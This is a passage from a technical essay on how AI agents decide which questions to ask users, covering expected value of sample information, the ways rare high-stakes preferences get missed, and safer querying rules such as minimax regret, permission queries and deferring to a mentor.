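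The advice that carries over is to record probabilities as well as decisions. An agent that records a 0.1% chance that the user needs some files, rather than just "delete", can reconsider if deleting needed files becomes more harmful. Gans makes a related point about reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the balance between helpfulness and other aims will change, it can be better to keep the original model's range of responses and select among them once the current aims are known. But someone must still ask people what those aims are.

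Abbas and Hazen (2025), in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, address a different difficulty, that of comparing the value of information in one decision with its value in another. They consider departments of an organization that face separate decisions. One measure of value is the increase in expected utility, which corresponds to EVSI. Another is the most the organization should pay for the information. In one example, the first department can choose between nothing and an even gamble on winning or losing $1,000. The second can choose between $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. For a range of moderately cautious attitudes to risk, information about the first gamble gives the larger increase in expected utility, but the most the organization should pay is higher for information about the second.

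Abbas and Hazen prove that the two measures always agree across decisions only if utility is linear, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same however much the organization already has. They assume that the decisions are known, that every department shares one utility function, and that a single number, such as an amount of money, describes each result. For their advice on letting departments calculate values separately, they also assume that one department's payoffs are independent of the rest. So their work helps an agent compare questions across decisions that it can list, but doesn't justify asking about everything when the agent can't list them.

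An agent usually knows something about its future tasks, and a rough forecast is often enough to keep a criterion targeted. If rewards add up across tasks, the agent can value an answer by adding up its EVSI for each task, weighted by how often it expects that task. An extra decision never makes a free answer less valuable. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies this relation in general. Suppose the agent expects to choose a picture for its user three times, and the right kind is worth 1 unit more than the wrong kind. Knowing whether the user prefers the sea or mountains gains 0.5 units each time, or 1.5 in all. The question was worthless when the agent only had to clear out a folder, but it is now worth more than a perfect answer about the files.

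If even a rough forecast is impossible, the agent can look at extreme cases. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) defines the value of information as the largest gain it could bring under any set of payoffs. If this value is small, the agent has a strong reason not to seek the information, because it can't help much with any decision. When the value is large, the calculation shows which kind of payoffs would make the information matter most. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, suggest checking whether one source of information is better than another under a whole family of scoring rules. Such tests will often be inconclusive for questions about values, since almost any preference matters a great deal to some possible decision.

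The agent can also postpone a question until it knows whether the answer matters. If it can ask its user again next month, not knowing next month's tasks is a reason to wait. Another reason, which Wang and colleagues point out, is that stored preferences can go out of date. Asking many questions in advance makes more sense when the person won't be available later.

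## How rare high-stakes preferences get missed

Under EVSI, a preference that few people hold can still be worth asking about if the stakes are high enough. In the example of the old files, the agent asks about a need that has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, because it multiplies that chance by the 1,008 units a mistaken deletion would lose. A need ten times as rare would be equally worth asking about if the loss were ten times as large.

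Making the loss larger without making it rarer doesn't cause the agent to miss it either, because the agent would then plan to archive the files. So an agent with accurate beliefs protects the user by asking or by being cautious. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, the possible values and actions, and the model of how people answer. An error in any of these can make a valuable question look worthless.

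### A probability that is too low

As long as the agent plans to delete the files, a perfectly reliable answer is worth 1,008 × *p* units, where *p* is its probability that the user needs them. Asking interrupts the user, which subtracts 0.05 units, so the agent should ask if *p* is above 0.05/1,008, or about 1 in 20,000. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000 but the agent believes it is 1 in 50,000. It then deletes the files without asking, which is the right decision given its beliefs, and loses an average of 0.958 units per folder compared with asking. Out of every 1,000 users, about 999 avoid a small interruption and one loses 1,008 units.

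For this to happen, the agent's estimate has to be too low by a factor of 20. If the user's answers are less reliable, a much smaller error is enough.

| How often the user answers correctly | The agent stops asking if it thinks the chance is below | Size of error needed if the truth is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 20,000 | 20 times too low |
| 90% | 1 in 3,600 | 3.6 times too low |
| 80% | 1 in 1,800 | 1.8 times too low |
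| 70% | 1 in 1,090 | 1.1 times too low |

Errors of this size are easy to make about something rare. The prenatal-testing system, for instance, took its prior from 51 women. If one woman in 50 holds some view, more than a third of samples of that size will include nobody who holds it.

An agent that never asks about the files is slow to correct its error because it can discover the mistake only when someone complains. It is more likely than not to get through 500 folders before anyone does.

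A better rule for choosing questions may not make up for a bad prior. Merker and colleagues found that correcting their robot's prior helped more than targeting its questions. They also tried a partial correction, which told the robot which features were irrelevant but kept the misleading evidence about features people neglected in their demonstrations. This helped less than the full correction, so much of the benefit seems to have come from discarding that evidence.

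### Too few samples to include the danger

The calculation can also go wrong when the prior is right. Most systems can't consider every reward function, so they draw a sample from their beliefs. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the user needs the files, a sample of 100 reward functions will miss that case about 90% of the time (0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.90). Deletion is then best under every sampled reward function, so the agent estimates the EVSI at exactly zero.

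Most of the other samples contain one case, so the agent estimates the chance at 1%. That is high enough for it to plan to archive the files, and it then values a reliable answer at about 2 units. Its estimate of the answer's value is therefore usually 0 and occasionally about 2, but never close to the true value of 1.008.

Samples of this size are normal. Zhou and Biyik's method for neural networks draws 100 reward functions, and Wilde and colleagues used 200 sets of weights for their simulated car. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a paper on the failure of engineered systems, gives the rule of thumb that plain random sampling needs 10<sup>*r*+2</sup> samples to estimate a probability of about 10<sup>−*r*</sup> with an error of 10%. For a probability of one in a thousand, that is 100,000 samples.

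Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, measured how unreliable small samples can be. In one test, an engineer can measure a crack in a machine part before deciding whether to do maintenance. A failure would cost 1,000,000. Maintenance costs 100,000 and eliminates the risk, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of failure exceeds 10%. The chance is about 0.9% before the measurement, and a measurement would rarely raise it that high.

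The measurement is worth about 1,000. Friedli and colleagues estimated this value 100 times, each time from 100 simulated measurements. With plain random sampling, the estimates had a standard deviation of more than 1,700, so a single estimate could easily be far too low or several times too high. Drawing more of the sample from measurements that would change the decision cut the standard deviation to 188.

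The choice of EVSI formula also affects how accurate the estimate is. One formula averages the gain relative to the original plan, and the other subtracts the value of acting now. In a test on a slope that might collapse, the EVSI was a little over 1,000. Estimates had a standard deviation of about 1,000 with the first formula and about 26,000 with the second. With a cheaper repair, the second formula was more accurate.

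Some systems summarize their beliefs with a simple curve instead of a sample, and the curve can leave out an unlikely but disastrous outcome. Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, illustrate this with an operator who has a few noisy readings of a nuclear reactor's temperature. The operator's beliefs have two peaks, a large one at safe temperatures and a small one above the point of meltdown. The best decision is to shut the reactor down. But a single bell curve fitted in the usual way matches the large peak and largely misses the small one, so an operator who relied on it would leave the reactor running. Even an earlier method designed to account for the stakes made this mistake. Morais and Pillow's own method produced a curve that looked like a poor fit but led to the right decision.

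### Values and actions that aren't in the model

An agent can recover from a probability that is too low, but not from one that is zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the answer, which leaves zero at zero. Suppose the user has to keep the old files because they are evidence in a court case. If the agent's reward functions cover only disk space and how often the user opens each file, none of them can represent this requirement, and no answer will make the agent consider it.

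Worse, the agent may misread an answer about the missing value as evidence about something else. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with 500 simulated users of a robot arm. The users differed in how much they cared about three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. The robot saw one demonstration and then asked 10 questions.

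One of the methods was Bıyık and colleagues' DemPref, which starts with demonstrations and then asks questions. When DemPref had all three features, it beat a neural network that learned without any preset features. When one feature was missing, the neural network was ahead by the end. Each extra answer tended to make the robot's behaviour under DemPref worse, because DemPref treated answers about the missing feature as information about the other two.

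In another of their tests, the robot's model of the user's preferences included only reaching a goal. A simulated user corrected the robot's movements to keep a cup upright, and one method treated every correction as information about the distance to the goal.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a robot that estimates how well its known features explain a correction, and learns less from corrections those features explain badly. This partial protection reduced unintended learning, but it didn't identify the missing features.

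A missing action has a similar effect. If the agent's list contained only quick deletion and a slower, more secure deletion, knowing that the user needed the files wouldn't help it save them. The question would have an EVSI of zero, although 1,000 units were at stake. The agent would have to think of archiving the files before it could see a reason to ask.

The options in a question can also be too narrow. Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because a real robot could not safely carry out arbitrary ones. A filter that blocked unsafe movements would solve this, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite research showing that reward models trained on such comparisons give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. Filtering to protect people while they answer can therefore prevent the robot from learning what they most want it to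 avoid.

### Averaging over typical cases

Developers often choose questions by how much they would improve a system's average performance over the situations they expect it to face. This average can still reflect rare harms if it measures the reward that users lose. A mistake that loses 1,008 units in one folder out of 1,000 then averages about 1 unit per folder, ten times as much as a mistake that loses 1 unit in one folder out of ten. If developers count mistakes instead, the 1-unit mistake looks 100 times as important.

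They also need test cases that include the rare situation. About 60% of the time, a set of 500 folders would contain none that the user needs.

Some methods favour typical cases by design. In *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) study models that cannot match reality under any parameter setting. They show that the resulting errors can grow if the training data differ from the cases the model will face. One of their rules for choosing questions therefore multiplies a question's information gain by a factor that is larger when the question makes the data more like the expected cases. When they fitted a straight line to data from a curve, the line predicted new cases better if the data were chosen by this rule than if they were chosen by information gain alone or at random.

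For an agent that works with folders, such a rule would favour questions about ordinary folders. That should improve the agent's predictions on average, but it makes the agent less likely to ask about the one folder in a thousand that matters most. In two other tests by Tang and colleagues, on locating signal sources and on timing blood samples after a drug dose, the most accurate method used the least typical data. It selected data that would push the model's estimates in the opposite direction to its built-in error.

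### How people answer questions about rare harms

Psychologists have found that people often don't judge a risk by multiplying how bad the outcome is by its probability, although EVSI calculations usually assume they do. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes people as giving small probabilities too much weight and feeling losses more strongly than gains.

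Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied how this affects reward learning. One formula for the weight that a person gives to a probability *p* is

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$$

If *γ* is 1, the weight equals the probability. In the stronger of the two profiles that Tung and colleagues tested, *γ* is 0.5, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 gets a weight of about 7%.

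Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing some files would be 100 units worse for a user than keeping them, and that deleting them is 2 units better than archiving them if the user turns out not to need them. A 1-in-1,000 risk of losing 100 units is well worth taking for that gain, but a user who treats it as a 7% risk will choose to archive the files. An agent that assumes the user judged the risk correctly will conclude that losing the files would be at least 20 times as bad as it really is.

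Tung and colleagues studied the problem with a simulated robot that moved among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces. They ran 50 simulations of each of seven actions and recorded five features, including collisions and how close the robot came to people. Simulated users then compared the actions, some by expected reward and others by prospect theory. One learner assumed that every user judged by expected reward, while the other estimated the user's reward function and attitude to risk together.

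Each learner did best with the users it was designed for. When users followed prospect theory, the learner that assumed expected reward made clearly worse choices in new scenes, and more comparisons didn't close the gap. When users followed expected reward, the prospect theory learner did slightly worse because it had more to estimate.

This July 2026 study is preliminary and involved no human participants. It also provides little evidence about very rare harms. If a collision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each simulation, a set of 50 simulations would include no collision 95% of the time.

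People who learn about a risk from experience may make the opposite mistake. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, had students choose repeatedly between pairs of doors. In one group, the first door always lost 4 points. The second lost nothing 90% of the time and 40 points the other 10%, so both lost the same on average. The students chose the second door 79% of the time, as if they gave little weight to the large loss. Another group chose between a guaranteed 36 points and a 90% chance of 40, and took the gamble 91% of the time. Mason and colleagues conclude that people neglect a rare outcome somewhat less when it is also extreme.

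This neglect doesn't appear in every experiment. In *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, people who read about a 2.5% chance gave it an average weight of 16%. Two groups who learned the odds from experience gave it 11% and 9%. All three weights were far above 2.5%, and the overall differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

An agent therefore can't apply the same correction to every user. A user who has just read about data loss may exaggerate the danger of deleting files, while one who has deleted old folders for years without trouble may underestimate it.

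People may also fail to notice the danger in one of the options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) accounts for this by letting *β*, the Bradley–Terry model's measure of how carefully people answer, vary from question to question. If two plans differ by 5 units but the difference is so well hidden that *β* is 0.02, people choose the better one only 52.5% of the time. Fitting the usual model to those answers would give a difference of just 0.1 units, so the choice between the plans would be treated as unimportant when calculating EVSI.

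Asking more people is inefficient because the number of answers needed grows with 1/*β*². If *β* falls from 1 to 0.1, it takes about 100 times as many answers to find out which plan is better. Xing argues that choosing questions more cleverly is no substitute for making people pay attention to the difference. Failure to pay attention to the difference may explain why paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic slipped into their coding sessions.

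### Nobody sees the questions that the agent dismissed

Another objection is that an agent using EVSI judges relevance by its own beliefs, and the user sees only the questions that pass. If the agent never asks about the files, the user has no reason to object until they are gone. The user also can't tell whether the agent already knew the answer, thought the risk was too small or never realized that the files could matter.

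The more certain the agent is, the fewer questions it asks, whether or not its certainty is justified. Users therefore hear least from overconfident agents, the ones they most need to correct. When one system serves a million people, about 1,000 of them will have a need that occurs in one person in 1,000, and the same mistake can affect them all. A doctor's printed form that asks every patient about allergies doesn't have this problem, because anyone can read it and notice what it leaves out.

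An EVSI calculation can be easier to inspect than most human judgements, because the agent must estimate a probability and a loss, and it can record both for every question it rejects. A reviewer might see that the agent didn't ask about the files because it estimated a 1 in 50,000 chance that they would be needed and a loss of 1,008 units. To check that decision, the reviewer only needs to judge whether the chance could be above 1 in 20,000, the point at which asking becomes worthwhile.

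This answers part of the objection well. Developers who checked 3,000 past deletions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake if the true rate were 1 in 1,000. But to be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 20,000, they would need about 60,000 deletions with no mistakes. Individual users could never check this themselves. The records also contain only questions the agent thought of, so developers can use them to find a bad probability but not a missing feature or action.

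It matters which beliefs the system discloses. Participants better understood the purpose of questions from Merker and colleagues' robot when it told them which features to focus on. But the robot didn't mention the features it had dismissed as irrelevant, based on a language model's output from the task description. In a kitchen test with a real robot arm, the arm had to keep a knife away from a stove and a cat, while a mug, some Lego and a Rubik's cube counted as distractions. The robot's explanations wouldn't have told an owner with a fragile family mug how it planned to treat the mug.

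### Would a generic criterion do better?

Generic criteria such as information gain can also miss rare high-stakes preferences. They don't filter out questions that seem irrelevant, but information gain depends on the same prior as EVSI. If the agent's probability that the user needs the files falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, the question's EVSI falls by a factor of 20 and its information gain by a factor of about 14. Even at 1 in 1,000, the information gain is tiny, so an agent that was unsure about 50 matters of taste would ask about all of them before it asked about the files.

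D-optimal design has an advantage here because its choice of questions doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the answers, so a mistaken prior can't push the question about the files to the bottom of the list. If the feature set includes whether the user needs the files, the system will eventually ask about it. But the questions are spread over every feature, so with 1,000 features and 20 questions, the system would have little chance of reaching any particular one. For a rare preference, this approach works only if the person is willing to answer a very long questionnaire.

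None of these criteria can score a question about something outside the model, and generic ones can even steer the system away from evidence that the model is wrong. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) gives the example of a researcher who assumes a relationship is a straight line. Under that assumption, the most informative measurements are at the two ends of the range, so the researcher never measures the middle and wouldn't notice a curve.

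*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) shows a similar failure in a search for two hidden objects that emit a signal. Measurements chosen for information gain were close to both objects when the model was right, but the search missed both when some readings were corrupted and the model didn't allow for this.

The best argument for asking broadly is that people may say something unexpected. A targeted agent asks fewer questions on fewer subjects, so it hears fewer unexpected answers. If an agent asks a user an open question about their old files, the user might mention a court case that the agent had no way to represent.

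But the system has to recognize when an answer doesn't fit its model. DemPref's extra questions made the robot's behaviour worse because the method couldn't detect that its features didn't explain the answers. The neural network in the same experiment also chose its questions by information gain, but it did better with them than with random ones because it could learn from answers about any feature. The experiment shows that a generic criterion like information gain can help or harm, depending on what the model can represent. It didn't include a targeted criterion, so it can't show whether targeted or generic questions work better when a feature is missing.

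Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, treat the search for such surprises as a separate aim. Alongside information gain, they propose one score for experiments whose results would hold up if the model were somewhat wrong, and another for experiments that would reveal that it is wrong. An agent could use the second score to look for questions whose answers its current reward functions might fail to explain. Neither EVSI nor ordinary information gain rewards a question for this.

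## Querying rules that guard against rare harms

An agent that uses EVSI can miss a rare but serious preference because its prior is wrong, its sample of reward functions leaves the preference out, or its model has no feature that could represent it. Other rules make the agent rely less on its own probabilities. These rules differ in which of these failures they fix, and they require the user to answer more questions, accept a more cautious agent, or both.

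### Choosing the smallest worst-case regret

Minimax regret does without probabilities altogether. The agent keeps a set *R* of every reward function that is consistent with the person's answers so far. For each action, it finds the reward function in *R* under which that action would fall furthest short of the best one. This shortfall is the action's maximum regret, and the agent picks the action for which it is smallest:

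$$\text{MMR}(R) = \min_a \; \max_{r \in R} \; \max_{a'} \; \big[r(a') - r(a)\big]$$

In the example of the old files, deleting them has a maximum regret of 1,008 units, which occurs if the user needs them. Archiving them has a maximum regret of 2 units, which occurs if the user doesn't need them. The agent therefore archives the files, and it would do so whether the chance that the user needs them was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50,000.

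Guarding against a rare harm means losing some value in ordinary cases. If the chance really is 1 in 1,000, the agent gives up 0.99 units on average by not deleting the files. The choice also depends heavily on which reward functions the designer includes. Suppose the designer adds one under which keeping the files would be 2,000 units worse than deleting them, perhaps because a law requires the user to destroy them. Archiving then has a maximum regret of 2,000, so the agent deletes the files, however unlikely it is that such a law applies.

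In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) use minimax regret for systems that are unsure what their users want. They acknowledge that many people consider the criterion too cautious, and that adding an option can change the agent's choice among the others. But they argue that a realistic prior over many people's preferences is hard to build, while upper and lower limits are easier to get. Some clients also want a guarantee. In procurement, for example, clients objected to the possibility of missing out on savings, even when the odds were low.

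### Asking what lowers the worst case

While the minimax regret is above a set threshold, the agent keeps asking questions. After each answer, it removes the reward functions that contradict the answer and recalculates the regret.

Boutilier and colleagues' most successful method for choosing questions compares the option the agent would choose now with the one that could make it regret that choice most. The agent finds the most uncertain value in either option and asks whether that value is above the midpoint of its possible range. Wilde and colleagues' maximum-regret queries also compare two options, but they weight each loss by its probability, so a wrong prior can still result in poorly chosen queries.

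Suppose an agent is booking one of three hotels and knows only a range for how much the user would like each. (The numbers are invented.)

| Hotel | Possible reward | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to 8 | 4 |
| B | 3 to 10 | 5 |
| C | 1 to 5 | 9 |

The agent would book A, and its maximum regret is 4, which occurs if A is worth 6 and B is worth 10. B has the wider range, so the agent asks whether B is worth more than 6.5. If the user says no, the agent books A with a maximum regret of 0.5. If the user says yes, it books B with a maximum regret of 1.5. Either answer reduces the maximum regret by more than half.

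Suppose a fourth hotel could be worth anything from 0 to 9 but is fully booked. A system that always asks about the widest range would ask about this hotel first, and the answer would not help it choose. Boutilier and colleagues tested a rule like this, and it performed poorly for this reason.

In Boutilier and colleagues' car-rental task, the system had 150 unknown numbers to learn about each simulated user. Over 45 runs, the average minimax regret fell from about 18% of the best option's value to under 2% after 80 questions, and almost to zero after 160. In a house-buying task, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. That is too many questions for most purchases, though Boutilier and colleagues consider 160 reasonable for high-stakes ones. The prenatal-testing system, which had a prior, never asked more than 16 questions. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but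 proving that no serious mistake is possible generally takes more questions than making one unlikely.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to policies, where each action affects what the agent can do next. In 20 random tasks with 50 unknown rewards each, fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average brought the minimax regret to zero, which meant the system had found a policy that was certain to be optimal. At that point, 68% of its original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of their ranges. The system had found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove it.

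Minimax regret avoids the problem of a wrong prior because it doesn't use a prior. It also avoids sampling error if the agent searches the whole set of reward functions, but Regan and Boutilier could do this exactly only for small problems. Their faster approximation may understate the worst case. Minimax regret doesn't correct for features or actions missing from the model.

The method also relies on accurate answers. If the user answers one question wrongly, the agent permanently rules out the true reward function, so its guarantee no longer covers that function. Boutilier and colleagues tested only simulated users who made no mistakes, and they say practical tools will have to handle users' errors.

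### Asking permission before causing side effects

Another approach is to forbid the agent from changing anything unless the person has explicitly allowed it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The quickest route crosses a carpet and would dirty it. The other routes go through an open door, past some boxes and through a closed door that the robot would have to open. To get past the boxes, the robot can move one of two of them or take a longer path around them all. Only the user knows whether the boxes contain anything fragile.

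The robot works as follows:

1. It sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure about. It treats the uncertain ones as forbidden.
2. It works out the best plan for each combination of permissions that it might receive. If none of these plans would change a feature, the robot never asks about it. In the example, this rules out a third box and a third door.
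3. It chooses up to *k* features to ask about in a single query. For each possible set, it calculates how much worse off it could be than if it had asked about the best set of the same size, and it picks the set for which this figure is lowest.
4. It follows the best plan that changes only what the user has allowed.

Permission to move a box is useless if the robot is not allowed to open the closed door, so the method considers which permissions the robot needs together. A myopic score could miss this dependency.

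The main advantage is that the robot's safety doesn't depend on how well it chooses its questions. A designer can use a rough heuristic to pick them, and the worst result is a slower route. With EVSI, an error in the score can lead the agent to skip the question and then cause the harm.

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets and at least one route that avoided them all. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. A simpler method that built its query greedily did almost as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or nearly all of them. Their algorithm's advantage was greatest when there were many relevant carpets and the robot could ask about only some of them.

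The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and wants a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that doesn't yet have a safe plan. It needs to find one, or prove that none exists, in as few questions as possible. Suppose the longer path around the boxes doesn't exist. If the user allows the robot to dirty the carpet, that one answer gives it a safe plan. If the user forbids both dirtying the carpet and opening the closed door, those two answers prove that no safe route exists, and the robot needn't ask about the boxes.

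Asking first about the change the user is most likely to allow can take more questions than necessary. In one example, two routes share an obstacle, and each also has one of its own. The user has a 50% chance of letting the robot disturb the shared obstacle and a 60% chance of letting it disturb each of the others. The robot asks 1.7 questions on average if it starts with the shared obstacle, because a single refusal there blocks both routes, and 2.24 if it starts with one of the others.

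Zhang and colleagues' rule scores each question by how much progress it should make towards either conclusion. In tests on 200 random layouts per setting, with up to 14 carpets, two versions of the rule needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. Calculating that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either version took.

The 2020 method does use a prior probability that the user will allow each change. If these probabilities are wrong, the robot asks its questions in a worse order, but it still can't mistake a forbidden change for a permitted one. Permission queries also prevent sampling error from causing unauthorized changes.

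Neither paper solves the problem of missing features. Both assume that the robot has a complete list of what its actions might change and that the user understands each item. A user who lets the robot open a door might assume it will close the door before the cat gets out. The rule also doesn't prevent harm from leaving things as they are, such as a tap that is already running. And asking permission protects people only if they read the request carefully enough, which most of Anthropic's paid testers apparently didn't do when a dangerous command appeared.

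### Assuming the worst and deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to protect against harms that designers can't list in advance. Their agent is an idealized one that can do unlimited computation. It learns from rewards and can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates its probabilities over a set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from the agent's actions.
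2. It takes the most probable world-models, one after another, until together they cover more than a share *β* of its beliefs, such as 95%.
3. It works out each policy's expected reward under the least favourable of these models, and picks the policy for which this worst case is best.
4. It draws a plausible world-model and a plausible model of the mentor from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do. If this beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

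Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before. To see why, take any such event and imagine a world-model that is identical to the true one except that all rewards stop forever once the event occurs. The two models make the same predictions until then, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If *β* is high enough, the agent keeps the disastrous model in its set, expects nothing from any plan that causes the event, and either does something else or asks the mentor. If *w* is the disastrous model's prior probability, the chance that the agent's own choice ever causes the event first is at most

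$$\frac{1 - \beta}{w}$$

The prior therefore still matters. If *w* is 0.1% and *β* is 95%, the formula gives a limit of 50, which guarantees nothing. To bring the limit down to 1%, *β* has to be 99.999%.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. Both results assume that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that rewards never fall below some positive amount. They don't give a time limit for either result, and nobody could run the agent on a realistic set of world-models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of its caution.

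This method does more than the others to solve the problem of missing features, because nobody has to describe the harmful event to the agent. But the proof defines events by the agent's actions and observations. If the agent can't observe any difference between files a user needs and files they don't, the guarantee can't cover deleting the wrong ones. The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence of an event, so it no longer applies once the mentor has caused that event.

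### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A more practical way to use a mentor is to ask when the present situation is unlike any earlier one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a long series of decisions, any of which could cause irreparable harm. If *μ<sub>t</sub>* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product

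$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, not just its average performance per step, to approach the mentor's as the number of steps grows.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the share of steps at which the agent asks falls towards zero, in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many separate regions that the agent can't ask about most of them. The agent can't learn the right action in one region from the right action in another, so it has to guess, and over enough steps its wrong guesses make a catastrophe almost certain.

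The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance *d* apart, copying the mentor's action between them must change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* × *d*, for some constant *L*.

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor. At most steps, it picks one of these policies and looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action that the policy recommends. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the recommended action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving the weights. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity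 check limits the harm from each one.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent of this kind can also earn nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, even if some errors are irreversible and nobody ever resets the agent. In both papers, the share of steps that need a query falls towards zero, but it can fall very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the 2025 limit on the number of queries in *T* steps grows roughly as

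$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 queries in a million steps if one number describes each situation, and about 530,000 if 10 numbers do. The 2025 paper calls its rates "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large and says that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It suggests starting the agent with existing data so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

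This approach needs no prior over reward functions and no sample of them, so it avoids both of those failures. It can also help with a missing feature, because an unfamiliar situation triggers a question even if the agent has no idea what might go wrong. But the agent has to measure similarity in a way that reflects the danger. For example, a folder of evidence for a court case may look just like every other old folder. The 2025 paper assumes that the agent measures these distances perfectly, and compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The mentor also has to be available and careful, since the agent learns to be only about as safe as the mentor.

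### Giving bad outcomes more weight

A designer who wants to keep scoring questions with probabilities can make the scores more cautious. In March 2026, Abdulsamad and colleagues proposed a worst-case information gain that allows for errors in both the prior and the answer model, as if an adversary could alter both within limits.

This protects the agent against questions that only seem informative, but it doesn't help with rare harms, because the adversary is designed to reduce information rather than to make a decision go badly. With a trust setting *α* of 0.5 and a user who always answers correctly, the question about photographs still scores 1 bit, while the question about the old files falls from 0.011 bits to 0.003. The ratio between them rises from almost 90 to almost 350. The adversary also can't give any probability to a reward function that the agent has ruled out, because the method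 would count that as an infinitely large change. It therefore can't add a feature that is missing from the agent's reward functions.

Risk-averse scoring instead changes how the agent weighs outcomes. One common measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. The agent picks the action with the highest such average, and values a question by how much the answer would raise that average. The table shows what a perfectly reliable answer about the old files is worth under each measure.

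| Agent's probability that the user needs the files | Average over all outcomes | Average over the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.008 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

If an interruption loses 0.05 units, an agent using ordinary EVSI asks only when it believes the chance of harm is at least about 1 in 20,000, so it won't ask at 1 in 50,000. An agent that averages over the worst 1% of cases will ask at 1 in 50,000 and stops asking only below about 1 in 2 million. It can therefore underestimate the chance by a factor 100 times larger and still ask.

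The extra caution can also stop the agent from asking. Suppose the agent correctly puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, but the user answers correctly only 90% of the time. Under ordinary EVSI, the answer is worth 0.71 units. The risk-averse agent values it at zero, because even after a "no" the remaining risk is too high for it to delete the files. It archives them without asking, and nearly all its users lose 2 units compared with deletion.

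Risk-averse scoring compensates for a prior that is too low but not zero. But it makes sampling error more of a problem, because the worst 1% of a sample of 100 reward functions is a single function. It also doesn't help with missing features or actions.

### Reserving part of the budget

A designer can also combine rules, for example by using EVSI to choose most of the questions and reserving the rest for cases where the possible loss is severe or for coverage, meaning questions chosen without regard to their estimated value.

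Asking about random topics does little for any one user. Suppose an agent can ask 20 questions and picks the topics of four of them at random from 1,000 possibilities. The chance that one of those four is about the old files is only 0.4%. But if the same system serves a million users, it collects about 4,000 answers on each topic. If one person in 1,000 needs their old files, about four of those 4,000 people will say so, while a prior of 1 in 50,000 would predict about 0.08 such answers. The random questions can therefore correct the prior for everyone else, even if they rarely help the people who answer them.

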